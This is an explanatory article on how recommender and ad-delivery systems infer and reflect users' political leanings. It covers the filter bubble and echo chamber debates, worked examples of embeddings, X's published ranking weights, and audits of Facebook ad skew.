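# Recommender systems that learn and reflect audience biases

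## What does it mean for a system to learn and reflect an audience's biases?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* calls these systems the engine of Facebook and YouTube, and describes TikTok as driven almost purely by one. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* explains that social media feeds mostly work by predicting what a person is likely to engage with. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines recommender systems more broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or determine its order or prominence (Prighter, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*), so even a feed sorted by date would seem to qualify. Researchers usually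 mean something narrower. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) defines recommenders as algorithms that suggest items or provide solutions based on users' preferences or requests.

Recommender systems learn from engagement data, the record of users' likes, replies, shares, clicks, watch time, blocks and reports. People's beliefs affect what they click on, so a system that predicts clicks well will often carry some trace of those beliefs, even if the platform never asks about them. In this sense the system "learns" a bias, meaning a lean in one direction and not necessarily an error, though its software need not contain anything that looks like an opinion. It "reflects" the bias when the items it selects lean the same way.

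### One user, one cycle

Nora, an imagined user, lives in a city whose council wants to ban cars from the centre. She opens an app for short videos and posts, and the system shows her ten items, including one video against the ban and one in favour. She watches the video against the ban to the end and swipes past the other after three seconds. The system records each reaction with the item that prompted it and raises its estimate of how long she will watch videos like the one she finished. It then scores the available items, usually by a weighted sum of such predictions, and the next ten it shows her include three against the ban.

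The estimate also draws on other people's behaviour. If users who finished the same video also tend to watch a motoring channel, the system may recommend that channel to Nora even though she has never looked for it. The system has therefore learned partly about Nora and partly about an audience she resembles. It may also be wrong about her, for example if she watched to the end because she recognised her own street.

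Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, put the cycle into notation. An account has fixed signals S that the platform can see or infer, such as age or location. At each step t the platform serves an item Z<sub>t</sub> and the user responds with an action B<sub>t</sub>. The history is the list of these pairs so far:

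H<sub>t</sub> = {(Z<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>1</sub>), …, (Z<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub>)}

The recommender system is an unknown function that takes S and the history H<sub>t−1</sub> and returns a probability distribution over the items it could serve next. The history contains reactions only to items the system served, so it doesn't include how Nora would have reacted to a video she was never shown.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same feedback loop at the scale of a whole platform, where users' choices make up the dataset, the platform trains the system on that dataset, and the trained system influences the choices used in the next round of training. The paper also notes that researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their systems, and that the available data typically record what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand.

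### Bubbles and chambers

Nora's taste for the first video may partly come from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, believe and remember what fits one's existing view. Confirmation bias often goes with selective exposure, in which people themselves choose sources and items that agree with them. Both are much older than recommender systems. People have long bought newspapers for their politics, for example. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* that it is still unclear how selective exposure and recommender systems affect each other, because earlier studies concentrated on one or the other.

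A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by personalisation rather than the person's own choice. An echo chamber is a group in which people mostly hear views like their own, whatever the cause. Someone who reads one partisan newspaper and talks politics only with fellow subscribers may live in an echo chamber without any algorithm. If a video app's recommendations have come to favour one political side, its user may be in a filter bubble on that app but not in an echo chamber, because they regularly argue with relatives who disagree.

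The literature does not keep to this usage. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* treats a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both. Pappalardo and colleagues treat filter bubbles as an effect on individuals and echo chambers as an effect on groups. However, they define a filter bubble only as items conforming to a person's preferences or beliefs, without specifying the cause, so a researcher could report a filter bubble that the user had created through their own choices.

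People fear that filter bubbles and echo chambers will produce affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side. Researchers distinguish this from ideological polarization, which is disagreement about policy. One can change without the other. For example, Nora could come to despise supporters of the car ban without changing her own view of the ban.

### Where the worry came from

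In 2001 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Republic.com*, a book about the internet and democracy, and summarised its argument in an essay in *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001). The essay criticises the "Daily Me", a phrase Sunstein takes from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT for a news package whose reader has chosen every component in advance. Most of the services in the essay relied on users' explicit choices. Zatso.com, for example, let users pick the topics of a personal newscast. The television recorder TiVo also learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes.

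Sunstein argued that a diverse democracy needs people to come across material they would not have chosen, and needs most citizens to share some experiences. Perfect filtering would erode both. The essay also predicts that if like-minded people sort themselves into separate discussions online, the groups will drift apart and extremist groups will often become more extreme. This prediction rests on group polarization, the finding that after discussion the members of a group tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein gives two explanations. A group that leans one way will produce more arguments for that side, so its members hear a lopsided set of reasons. People also want others in the group to think well of them, so they adjust their position towards the dominant one.

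In *Shaking Hands*, an early reply, Schudson argued that the concern was exaggerated because common experience comes from everyday life as well as from the media, and the everyday kind had not generally been diminishing.

Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser blamed the software rather than the reader's choices. Penguin Random House, the publisher of *The Filter Bubble* (2011), traces the book to December 2009, when Google began customising search results for each user. An extract published by Outlook Business as *Cause for Concern* describes the new filters as "prediction engines" that keep refining a theory of who each user is and what they will want next. Pariser names three differences from older media. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because Google does not disclose its assumptions about the user. People also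 do not choose to enter it the way they choose a conservative or liberal news source. Pariser predicts that personalisation, a force "pulling us apart", will leave people with less information in common and will become harder to avoid as long as it raises profits.

In *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, Pariser also complained that the things people are likely to click on are not the things they need to know. This problem of quality would exist even if the clicks had no political lean.

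Sunstein's and Pariser's arguments fit together less well than people often suppose, because Sunstein's evidence comes from groups whose members talk to each other, while Pariser's bubble contains one person. Someone reading a skewed feed alone does see a lopsided set of arguments, so the first of Sunstein's two mechanisms could still operate. The second, the wish to look good to the group, doesn't apply because there is no group. Social media combine the two situations, since a ranked feed also includes other people's replies and approval.

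### Three claims that need separate evidence

Both books encourage readers to move quickly from the claim that a system infers a person's leaning, to the claim that it narrows what the person sees, to the claim that the narrower exposure changes what the person believes. Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

Suppose Nora also has a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. Of the last hundred posts about the car ban in that feed, 70 oppose it. In her ranked feed, 69 of the last hundred do. The system predicts which posts against the ban she will read to the end. It has also learned that she stops to argue with some of the posts in favour, so it places those high as well. Nora opposed the ban before she installed the app and would oppose it just as firmly if she had never installed it. The system has correctly inferred her leaning without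 narrowing the range of opinion she sees or changing her mind. The inference could still affect, for instance, which advertisements she sees.

The example also shows that the result depends on what the ranked feed is compared with. Seventy posts out of a hundred is one-sided, but that imbalance comes from Nora's own choice of whom to follow. The ranked feed is no narrower than her chronological feed. Both feeds might look narrow compared with everything people in her city post about the ban, and selective exposure would account for most of that difference.

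The claim about inference should be tested by comparing the system's estimate with what Nora later does, or with what she says when asked. Testing the claim about narrowing requires comparing her feed with one that has less personalisation or none. The claim about belief is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing Nora with similar people who have had a different feed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, similarly distinguish between the recommendations a system supplies, the items people then consume, and the effect on their attitudes. They note that few research designs connect the recommendations supplied to consumption and attitudes. In their own experiments, slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable short-term polarizing effect on their attitudes.

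### What each kind of study can show

Much of the research is observational, and its results depend heavily on method. Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. Studies that map who associates with whom on a platform often supported their existence, while surveys and studies of people's wider media use tended to dispute it. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted. If conservatives cluster together on a map of retweets, that shows that like-minded people gather, but not whether a recommender system brought them together. The Reuters Institute argues that data from a single platform can never establish an echo chamber, since a person in a partisan group on Twitter may also watch the BBC.

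An **audit** probes a live system from outside, by comparing what it serves to different accounts. Pariser did this in its crudest form, by running a search on Google alongside a friend and finding the results almost entirely different. Two people differ in many ways at once, however, and the same difficulty affects far larger audits. Morosini and colleagues state it precisely. Let Y be some property of what an account receives, such as the share of political posts, and let π be the account's way of behaving. To learn how a platform responds to, say, a user's age, an auditor would want to change the age signal from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>1</sub> and keep the behaviour fixed:

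Δ<sub>π</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>) = E[Y | S = s<sub>1</sub>, π] − E[Y | S = s<sub>0</sub>, π]

Real users of different ages behave differently, so an audit that recruits them cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of behaviour. "Sock puppets", accounts run by the researchers, allow more control, but they usually follow simple scripts, which often differ with the type of user being imitated. Morosini and colleagues had a language model decide how each of 14 invented personas would react to posts on X, gave every persona 80 accounts, and varied only the age, gender or location that the platform could see. Audits like this provide direct evidence about narrowing, and about inference to the extent that the feed responds to the account's signals or behaviour. They cannot test the claim about belief, because sock puppets have no beliefs to change.

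In a **simulation**, both the platform and its users are models. Researchers can rerun it from the same starting point, change one setting and follow the loop for as many rounds as they like, which is close to impossible on a real platform. The result shows what would happen if the assumptions held. If a programmer has built agents whose opinions move towards whatever they see, then opinion change in the output largely reflects that assumption. Using language models as users makes the behaviour richer, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) warns that it also adds decision processes that researchers only partly understand.

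A **survey experiment** shows real people randomly assigned posts inside a questionnaire and then asks for their views, so it can test whether content changes belief. It is less realistic, since participants report what they would do instead of doing it, and they see material they might never have chosen. Liu and colleagues stress that forcing everyone to watch a partisan video measures its effect on everyone, when the people who matter are those who would choose to watch it. They used a working imitation of YouTube, where participants picked from four recommended videos at a time and could watch up to five. Mock platforms like this restore choice, but the sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, a very small part of anyone's media use.

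A **field experiment** changes something in people's ordinary use of a platform. In the most powerful version, the company itself randomises users, as Twitter did when it kept one group on a chronological feed and gave another the personalised one. Such a study can test for narrowing and, if the researchers also survey the participants, for changes in belief. It requires the company's consent, which outside researchers seldom get. The standard analysis also assumes that treating one person does not affect another, which is false on a social network. If the personalised feed makes Nora angrier and she posts more, her cousin in the chronological group reads those posts. Comparing the two groups can then miss part of the personalised feed's effect on both.

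Independent researchers can work without the company's cooperation, but each method has limitations. A browser extension can reorder or label posts on the screen of anyone who agrees to install it, but it works only with what the platform has already sent, and the volunteers may not be typical users. Condom-Tibau and colleagues are more hopeful about open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can supply their own feeds to real users. They scored the established methods using their expert judgement and found none that combines high realism with even moderate control, reproducibility and independence from the platform. Open platforms come closer, although people who chose Bluesky may differ from the far larger number who stayed on Facebook.

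## How does a recommender infer what people think from what they do?

A recommender system can make a fair guess at Nora's view of the car ban without asking her about it and without analysing a word of any video. A record of who finished which video is enough. Collaborative filtering is the practice of predicting one person's reactions from those of people whose past reactions resemble theirs. Suppose the app holds this record of five users and four videos:

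| | Against the ban | Motoring | For the ban | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | finished | not yet shown | skipped | skipped |
| Omar | finished | finished | skipped | skipped |
| Priya | finished | finished | skipped | skipped |
| Tom | skipped | skipped | finished | finished |
| Ines | skipped | skipped | finished | finished |

Omar and Priya match Nora on all three videos she has seen, and both finished the motoring video. A collaborative filter would therefore predict that Nora will finish it too.

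The record can also be reduced to nine numbers, one for each of the five users and four videos. Nora, Omar and Priya get +1, and Tom and Ines get −1. The motoring video and the video against the ban get +1, and the other two get −1. Multiplying a user's number by a video's number gives +1 for "finished" or −1 for "skipped". The results match all nineteen reactions in the table and also predict the missing one in Nora's row.

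Anyone who knew the videos would probably describe these numbers as positions on the car ban, but the calculation used no information about the videos' content, and nobody labelled any user or video as for or against the ban. The axis appeared because people who share a view of the ban tended to finish the same videos.

The axis may not measure opinion. The system would produce the same numbers if Nora, Omar and Priya owned cars and the other two did not. A driver who supports the ban but enjoys motoring videos could be placed at +1, and the system would have no data to correct this until that driver's clicks differed from other drivers' clicks.

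### The arithmetic of embeddings

Real records are much less tidy, so one number per user is not enough. Systems give every user and every item an embedding, a longer list of numbers that places both in the same space. Two numbers are enough to show the method. Say that Nora's embedding is (0.8, −0.6), that the video against the ban sits at (0.7, −0.5) and that the video in favour sits at (−0.6, 0.4). To compare a user with a video, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, which gives the dot product:

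Against the ban: 0.8 × 0.7 + (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86

For the ban: 0.8 × (−0.6) + (−0.6) × 0.4 = −0.48 − 0.24 = −0.72

A high dot product means the user's and the video's vectors point in similar directions, so the system would recommend the anti-ban video.

The numbers come from training. A system usually begins with random embeddings, predicts reactions it already has on record, and adjusts the embeddings to reduce its errors. Suppose Nora unexpectedly watches the video in favour of the ban to the end. The prediction was −0.72 and the outcome was 1, an error of 1.72. A simple training rule moves Nora's embedding towards the video's embedding by a fraction of that error, here a tenth:

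(0.8, −0.6) + 0.1 × 1.72 × (−0.6, 0.4) ≈ (0.70, −0.53)

Her dot product with the video in favour rises from −0.72 to −0.63, and her dot product with the video against falls from 0.86 to 0.75. This one surprising reaction changes her estimates for both videos, including the one she did not watch this time. Real systems take much smaller steps and also adjust the videos' embeddings.

Neither of Nora's two numbers means "politics". If an engineer rotated the whole space so that Nora sat at (1, 0), the video against the ban would land at about (0.86, 0.02) and the video in favour at about (−0.72, −0.04). Every dot product would stay the same, so every recommendation would too. The first number would now look a lot like a political axis. In the original coordinates, that same axis is a combination of both numbers, so an engineer searching the system for a "politics" column would not find one.

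### X's feed, from request to prediction

X is the best public example of a working system because it is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The company, then called Twitter, first published code in March 2023. It released the code of a new system in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August. The notes to the May release describe the new design (X, 2026).

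When Nora opens the "For You" feed, the system fetches her engagement history and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two components. Thunder, which keeps recent posts in memory, supplies those from accounts she follows, and Phoenix searches for posts from everyone else.

Phoenix does this with a two-tower model, a pair of neural networks that produce embeddings in the same space. The user tower turns Nora's features and history into one embedding, and the candidate tower does the same for each post. According to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the user tower in the January code is a transformer whose outputs the system averages, and the candidate tower is a small two-layer network that combines information about the post and its author. The system can calculate the posts' embeddings ahead of time. When Nora's request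 arrives, it only has to compute her embedding and many dot products, so it can search millions of posts quickly.

X also scales all these embeddings to the same length, so only their direction matters. With this scaling, the dot products of the two videos about the ban with Nora's embedding would have been almost exactly 1 and −1. A drawback of the two-tower method is that all the system's information about Nora has to fit into one list of numbers before it is compared with any particular post.

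The ranking stage removes that restriction for the remaining few thousand posts. Filters first take out duplicates, old posts, posts Nora has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted. A second transformer then processes her history together with the candidates. A transformer is a neural network that weighs the elements of a sequence against one another, so it can give Nora's reaction to the car-ban video a lot of influence when the candidate is about traffic and very little when it is a recipe. X prevents the candidates from influencing one another, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts in its batch.

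The transformer outputs a separate probability for each of many actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post, rather than a single figure for relevance. Codepointer counted 18 of these probabilities in the January code, plus a predicted viewing time. Readers of later releases give different counts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August code, puts the number at about sixty, while Mick mentions 31 scores in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on a December release.

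### Ranking two posts

The system then combines the probabilities into a ranking score by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results:

Score = w<sub>1</sub> × P(action 1) + w<sub>2</sub> × P(action 2) + …

Actions such as likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

X left the weights out of the new system's first release and said in January that this was "for security reasons", as Engadget reported. The May release gave the formula but not their values. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates their publication to 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Its author read the code with the help of AI, which would be weak evidence alone, but the agency Foreground Digital (2026) gives the same two figures in a table of the August weights in *X published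 the real rules of reach*. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, also report a reply weight of 5.

Consider two posts by accounts that Nora follows. One is a photo of the city's new tram. The system gives her a probability of 0.20 of liking it and 0.01 of replying. The other argues that the car ban will ruin local shops, and here the probabilities are 0.02 for a like and 0.05 for a reply. Leaving all other actions aside, the scores are:

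Tram photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15

Shop post: 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26

The shop post ranks higher, although Nora is ten times as likely to like the photo. With a like weight of 0.5, the two posts would tie at a reply weight of 2.25, and any higher reply weight puts the shop post first. The sum is the same whether she would reply to agree or to object, which matters a great deal when a recommender has to infer people's values from their engagement.

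*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X then multiplies the scores of some posts by 0.75, namely posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. When one author has several posts in the ranking, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and the share never drops below 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other.

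Small changes in circumstances can therefore reverse the order of the two posts:

| Circumstances | Tram photo | Shop post |
|---|---|---|
| Both authors followed, no adjustment | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Nora and the photographer follow each other | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Nora does not follow the shop post's author | 0.15 | 0.195 |
| As above, and it is that author's second post | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Both authors followed, and P(report) is 0.001 for the shop post | 0.15 | 0.026 |

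The last row uses −234, the weight that the August code gives to a report. A predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that Nora will report the shop post removes nine tenths of the post's score.

X also reserves some room for posts it has little evidence about. The system can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. This slightly reduces the problem that a system only observes reactions to what it has already chosen to show.

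X says in its notes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics (rules of thumb set by people). That seems a fair description of how the transformer makes its predictions, but it poorly describes the later steps, where engineers chose the weights, the discount for unfollowed accounts and the bonus for mutual follows.

### What the weights mean

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what other people have already done. Soon after the August release, people missed this distinction, divided 234 by 0.5, and announced that one report cancels out 468 likes. The formula uses Nora's predicted chance of reporting the shop post, and Omar's may be quite different, so the same post can be near the top of one feed and absent from the other.

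The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much X values an action. According to a comment in the code, cited by Foreground Digital, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. Reports are very rare, so their probabilities are tiny, and they would hardly affect the score without a large weight. The same reasoning applies to copying a post's link, which has a weight of 20, forty times that of a like.

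Past likes can still matter indirectly. According to Codepointer's reading of the January code, the transformer receives figures on a post's engagement so far, so its predictions may change as the post gains likes.

The 2023 system, like the 2026 one, predicted how users would respond to a post. Li and Gao describe a neural network in the 2023 code that produced a probability for each action, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which analysed that release, refers to the "predicted probability of negative feedback". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, gave Engadget a different account, in which the 2023 version calculated a post's score from the number of likes, shares and replies it had received. The larger change is in the model's input. The 2023 network used several thousand features of users, authors and posts, many of them designed by engineers, whereas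 the new one relies mainly on the sequence of a user's past actions.

The weights have changed more than once. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. In August 2026 the ratio was 10 to 1. Mick reports that by December the like weight was 0.708 and the "not interested" weight had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72. If the reply weight is still 5, the tram photo now scores 0.19 and the shop post 0.26, so their order is unchanged. Mick also found new labels for posts written to attract replies. X says predicted replies to such posts no longer count in the ranking, but one of the switches that would activate this is not in the public code.

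Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election. When they replaced the original weights with the ones published in August 2026, the order of the posts barely changed. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.995, where 1 would mean they were identical. Much more drastic settings, such as counting only quotes, produced a very different ranking. This was a simulation with a reconstructed model, so it may not match the live feed, but it suggests that the ranking depends mostly on the system's predictions and that people who study each revision of the weights overestimate their importance.

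Those predictions are also the part that outsiders are least able to check. The January release contained no trained model or training data. X added a small trained model in May, and in August its vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker outside the company (reported in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). Running it would let an auditor see how a given history changes a given prediction, but not whether X's servers run the same model.

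In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 update of the older code, which X first published in 2023. The repository has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision in the finished timeline back to its source, and 13 times they reached a model, service, list or setting that the live system depends on but the release does not include. The components that filter and rank posts fell into the two least inspectable of their four categories. Even the numbers in the code may not be the ones in use, because X can override default values, such as the 0.75 discount for posts from unfollowed accounts, when the system runs.

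### How well behaviour predicts views and traits

X's model predicts actions, and predicting them well would not prove that it has captured anyone's beliefs. To test whether it has, researchers need people whose beliefs they know from another source.

The best-known test is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers, along with details from the volunteers' profiles and the results of psychological questionnaires. They built a table of users and the pages they had liked, then compressed it into 100 numbers per person. This is the same operation as giving Nora and the other users +1 or −1, on a larger scale. They used the traits only after this step, when they fitted a statistical model to predict each trait from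 the 100 numbers.

Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. It distinguished Black from white Americans in 95% of such pairs, and men from women in 93%. It was much less accurate at predicting whether a person's parents had stayed together until the person was 21, at 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Most predictions did not depend on obvious clues. For example, fewer than 5% of the users whom the study classed as gay had liked explicitly gay groups, yet the model separated gay from heterosexual men in 88% of pairs.

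These results show that likes contain a lot of information about political identity, but likes are weaker evidence about any one person than the percentages suggest. Telling a Democrat from a Republican is easier than classifying a stranger who may be neither. The evidence is even weaker for uncommon views. If 20 of 1,000 users hold a fringe opinion, a classifier that correctly labels 85% of those who hold it and 85% of those who don't will find 17 of the 20. It will also flag 147 of the other 980, so about nine in ten of the people it flags will not hold the opinion.

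The study is also old, and a public like on Facebook was a more deliberate statement than three seconds of watching. Current platforms have weaker signals but far more of them. Party identity is easy to infer because it correlates with age, religion, region and taste in music. A model that can distinguish Democrats from Republicans may still be unable to infer what Nora thinks about cars in the city centre.

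Li and Gao found a more recent example of this kind of pattern, in posts rather than people. They compared posts on X that had the same total engagement but linked to either low-credibility or high-credibility sources. Replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for the low-credibility posts and 46% for the high-credibility posts. They then tested a rule that lowers a post's score when the model predicts few replies and quotes. Although the rule had no access to the credibility ratings, it strongly reduced the scores of 63% of the low-credibility posts and 47% of the high-credibility ones.

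So behaviour carried information about credibility that the rule had not been given. The pattern would still be a very poor way to sort individual posts, because it caught nearly half of the reputable ones.

### Patterns and labels

When people say that an algorithm "knows" their politics, they may mean that it contains a predictive pattern, in which users with similar views have similar embeddings and receive similar predictions. They may also mean that it stores a label, such as a database field that records a user as conservative.

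Twitter's 2023 code did include something like a label, the term "author_is_republican", which caused some alarm when readers soon found it. Several observers pointed out that the published code did not show how the company used the term (Fortune, 2023). The name alone could not establish whether the label affected anyone's feed. Bekavac and Mayer's audit illustrates why such caution is sensible, because the 2025 release still contained 2023 code that the running system no longer reached. If they had not checked for this, they would have counted 36 references to settings as gaps in the live system.

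X also labels posts. The May 2026 release includes a service that sorts posts into categories and detects spam and policy violations. Although these labels describe posts, they can be hard to separate in practice from labels on readers. If Nora finishes forty posts that a classifier has labeled as local politics, her history amounts to a record of that interest, even if no field in her profile mentions it.

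A regulator can ask a company to disclose a stored label, and the user can ask to correct it, but a learned pattern is harder to find because it may be spread over hundreds of numbers that have no individual meaning. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that as decisions move into neural networks, even the engineers who work on them understand those decisions less and less.

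Investigators who have access to the embeddings can still test them for political information by repeating the second step of the 2013 study. They would find a few thousand users who have stated their politics, fit a model that predicts their politics from the embeddings, and test it on other users who have also stated theirs. If the model predicts well, the embeddings carry political information, whatever the company calls its variables. The company could use the same procedure to rebuild a deleted field such as "author_is_republican", so deleting the field would not remove its ability to sort users by party.

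## How do advertising systems choose who sees a message?

On Facebook, the advertiser decides who may see an ad, and the platform decides which of those people see it. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) calls the first stage targeting and the second delivery. Most public argument has been about targeting, but Facebook's predictions about its users can change an ad's audience a great deal during delivery.

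### Setting a target

Suppose a group that supports the car ban wants to advertise on Facebook in Nora's city. It can pick people by age, sex, location or interests. It can also upload a list of its members' names and email addresses, which Facebook matches to accounts to create a "custom audience". Facebook can then build a "lookalike audience" by identifying qualities that people on the list share and finding other users who have them.

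A lookalike audience built from the group's members would probably contain many people who already support the ban, although the group never asked for supporters. It could also reproduce the members' mix of sex or race. Meta tried to avoid this in ads for housing, jobs and credit by offering a substitute, Special Ad Audiences, that ignored age, gender and ZIP code. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that an outside audit found demographic bias persisted. Other data can stand in for a deleted field, as they could for X's "author_is_republican". Meta has since withdrawn the tool.

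### The auction

Belonging to the target audience only makes Nora eligible. Whenever her feed has room for an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads whose targets include her, and the one with the highest total value wins:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that Nora will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score depends partly on how often people hide the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user. Imana and colleagues note that Meta does not report those bids. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar ranking based on bids, campaign goals and quality score.

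Suppose two campaigns, one for the ban and one against it, both target every adult in the city and bid €2 per click. Both ads have a quality score of 0.01. The system estimates that Nora has a 3% chance of clicking the ad against the ban and a 1% chance of clicking the ad for it. For Tom, who watched the whole video in favour of the ban, the estimates are reversed.

| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
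| Ad against the ban | 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 | 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Ad for the ban | 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 | 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 |

Nora sees the ad against the ban and Tom sees the ad supporting it. Neither campaign asked for this, and the campaign for the ban may have preferred to reach Nora.

The campaign for the ban would have to bid more than €6 per click to show Nora its ad. It would be at a disadvantage even if its opponents stopped advertising. Against a shoe shop's ad with a total value of 0.05, the campaign would need to bid more than €4, while its opponents would need only about €1.33. When quality scores are equal, a campaign with a third of another's predicted response has to bid three times as much per click. The formula also contains no estimate of whether an ad would change Nora's mind.

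### Job and housing ads

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether ad delivery could skew an audience when the advertiser had not. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, running the ads they wanted to compare at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so that each faced the same competition from other advertisers. Any difference between the audiences should then have come from the ads' content.

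Facebook reports the sex of an ad's audience but not its race. The researchers therefore used public voter records from North Carolina to upload lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then estimate how many people of each race had seen an ad from Facebook's breakdown by region. For the housing ads, they also ran each ad with the regions swapped, in case people in one city liked luxury flats more than people in another.

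The job ads reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi company jobs. Audiences for the housing ads differed less, ranging from 51% to 72% Black.

Facebook appears to choose an ad's audience partly by analyzing its image, rather than mainly by showing the ad to everyone and then following the clicks. Ali and colleagues tested this by swapping the images of a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women in the audiences had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not significantly changed. They also made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When they targeted all American adults, the invisible masculine pictures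 still reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images before anyone responded.

The audience for an otherwise identical ad also varied with budget, from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. This kind of skew could arise even if Facebook made no predictions about relevance.

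These figures come from the researchers' own ads and may not hold for every lumber company. Ali and colleagues also distinguish skew from discrimination. Few people would object to a bodybuilding ad that mostly reaches men, but American law restricts discrimination in job and housing ads.

### Why the other side costs more

Most of the same team then spent $13,700 on political ads for *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). They used North Carolina voter records again, this time separating registered Democrats and Republicans by region. They ran an ad for Bernie Sanders, one for Donald Trump and a neutral one that encouraged people to vote. Democrats made up about 69% of the audience for the Sanders ad, 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad.

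Ali and colleagues found no significant skew when they targeted people who had donated to the campaigns. This is surprising, since donors presumably have stronger political views than ordinary registered voters. They speculate that Facebook may have known too little about these donors to estimate relevance. The skew returned when they used Facebook's categories of likely liberals and conservatives. It was usually weaker in audiences of more than 10,000 daily users, perhaps because a large group contains enough receptive people on both sides.

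The researchers also tried to reach an unsympathetic audience deliberately. They told Facebook to maximise the number of people reached and to show each person the ad no more than once a week. In an audience of conservatives, the first day's results were:

| Ad | Users reached | Cost per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

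The Sanders ad cost 40% more per impression than the Trump ad when shown to conservatives, while the Trump ad cost more when shown to liberals. After a week, with a budget of $100 a day for each ad and audience, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964.

The difference in cost between reaching liberals and conservatives widened as the people who were easy to reach ran out. The Sanders campaign's first thousand liberals cost about $5, and its first thousand conservatives about $10. Once the ad had reached 10,000 people in each group, the next thousand cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives. A campaign with little money may therefore stop before it reaches many people on the other side. Most political advertisers are in that position, since 82% of political ads on Facebook cost less than $100, according to research cited by Ali and colleagues.

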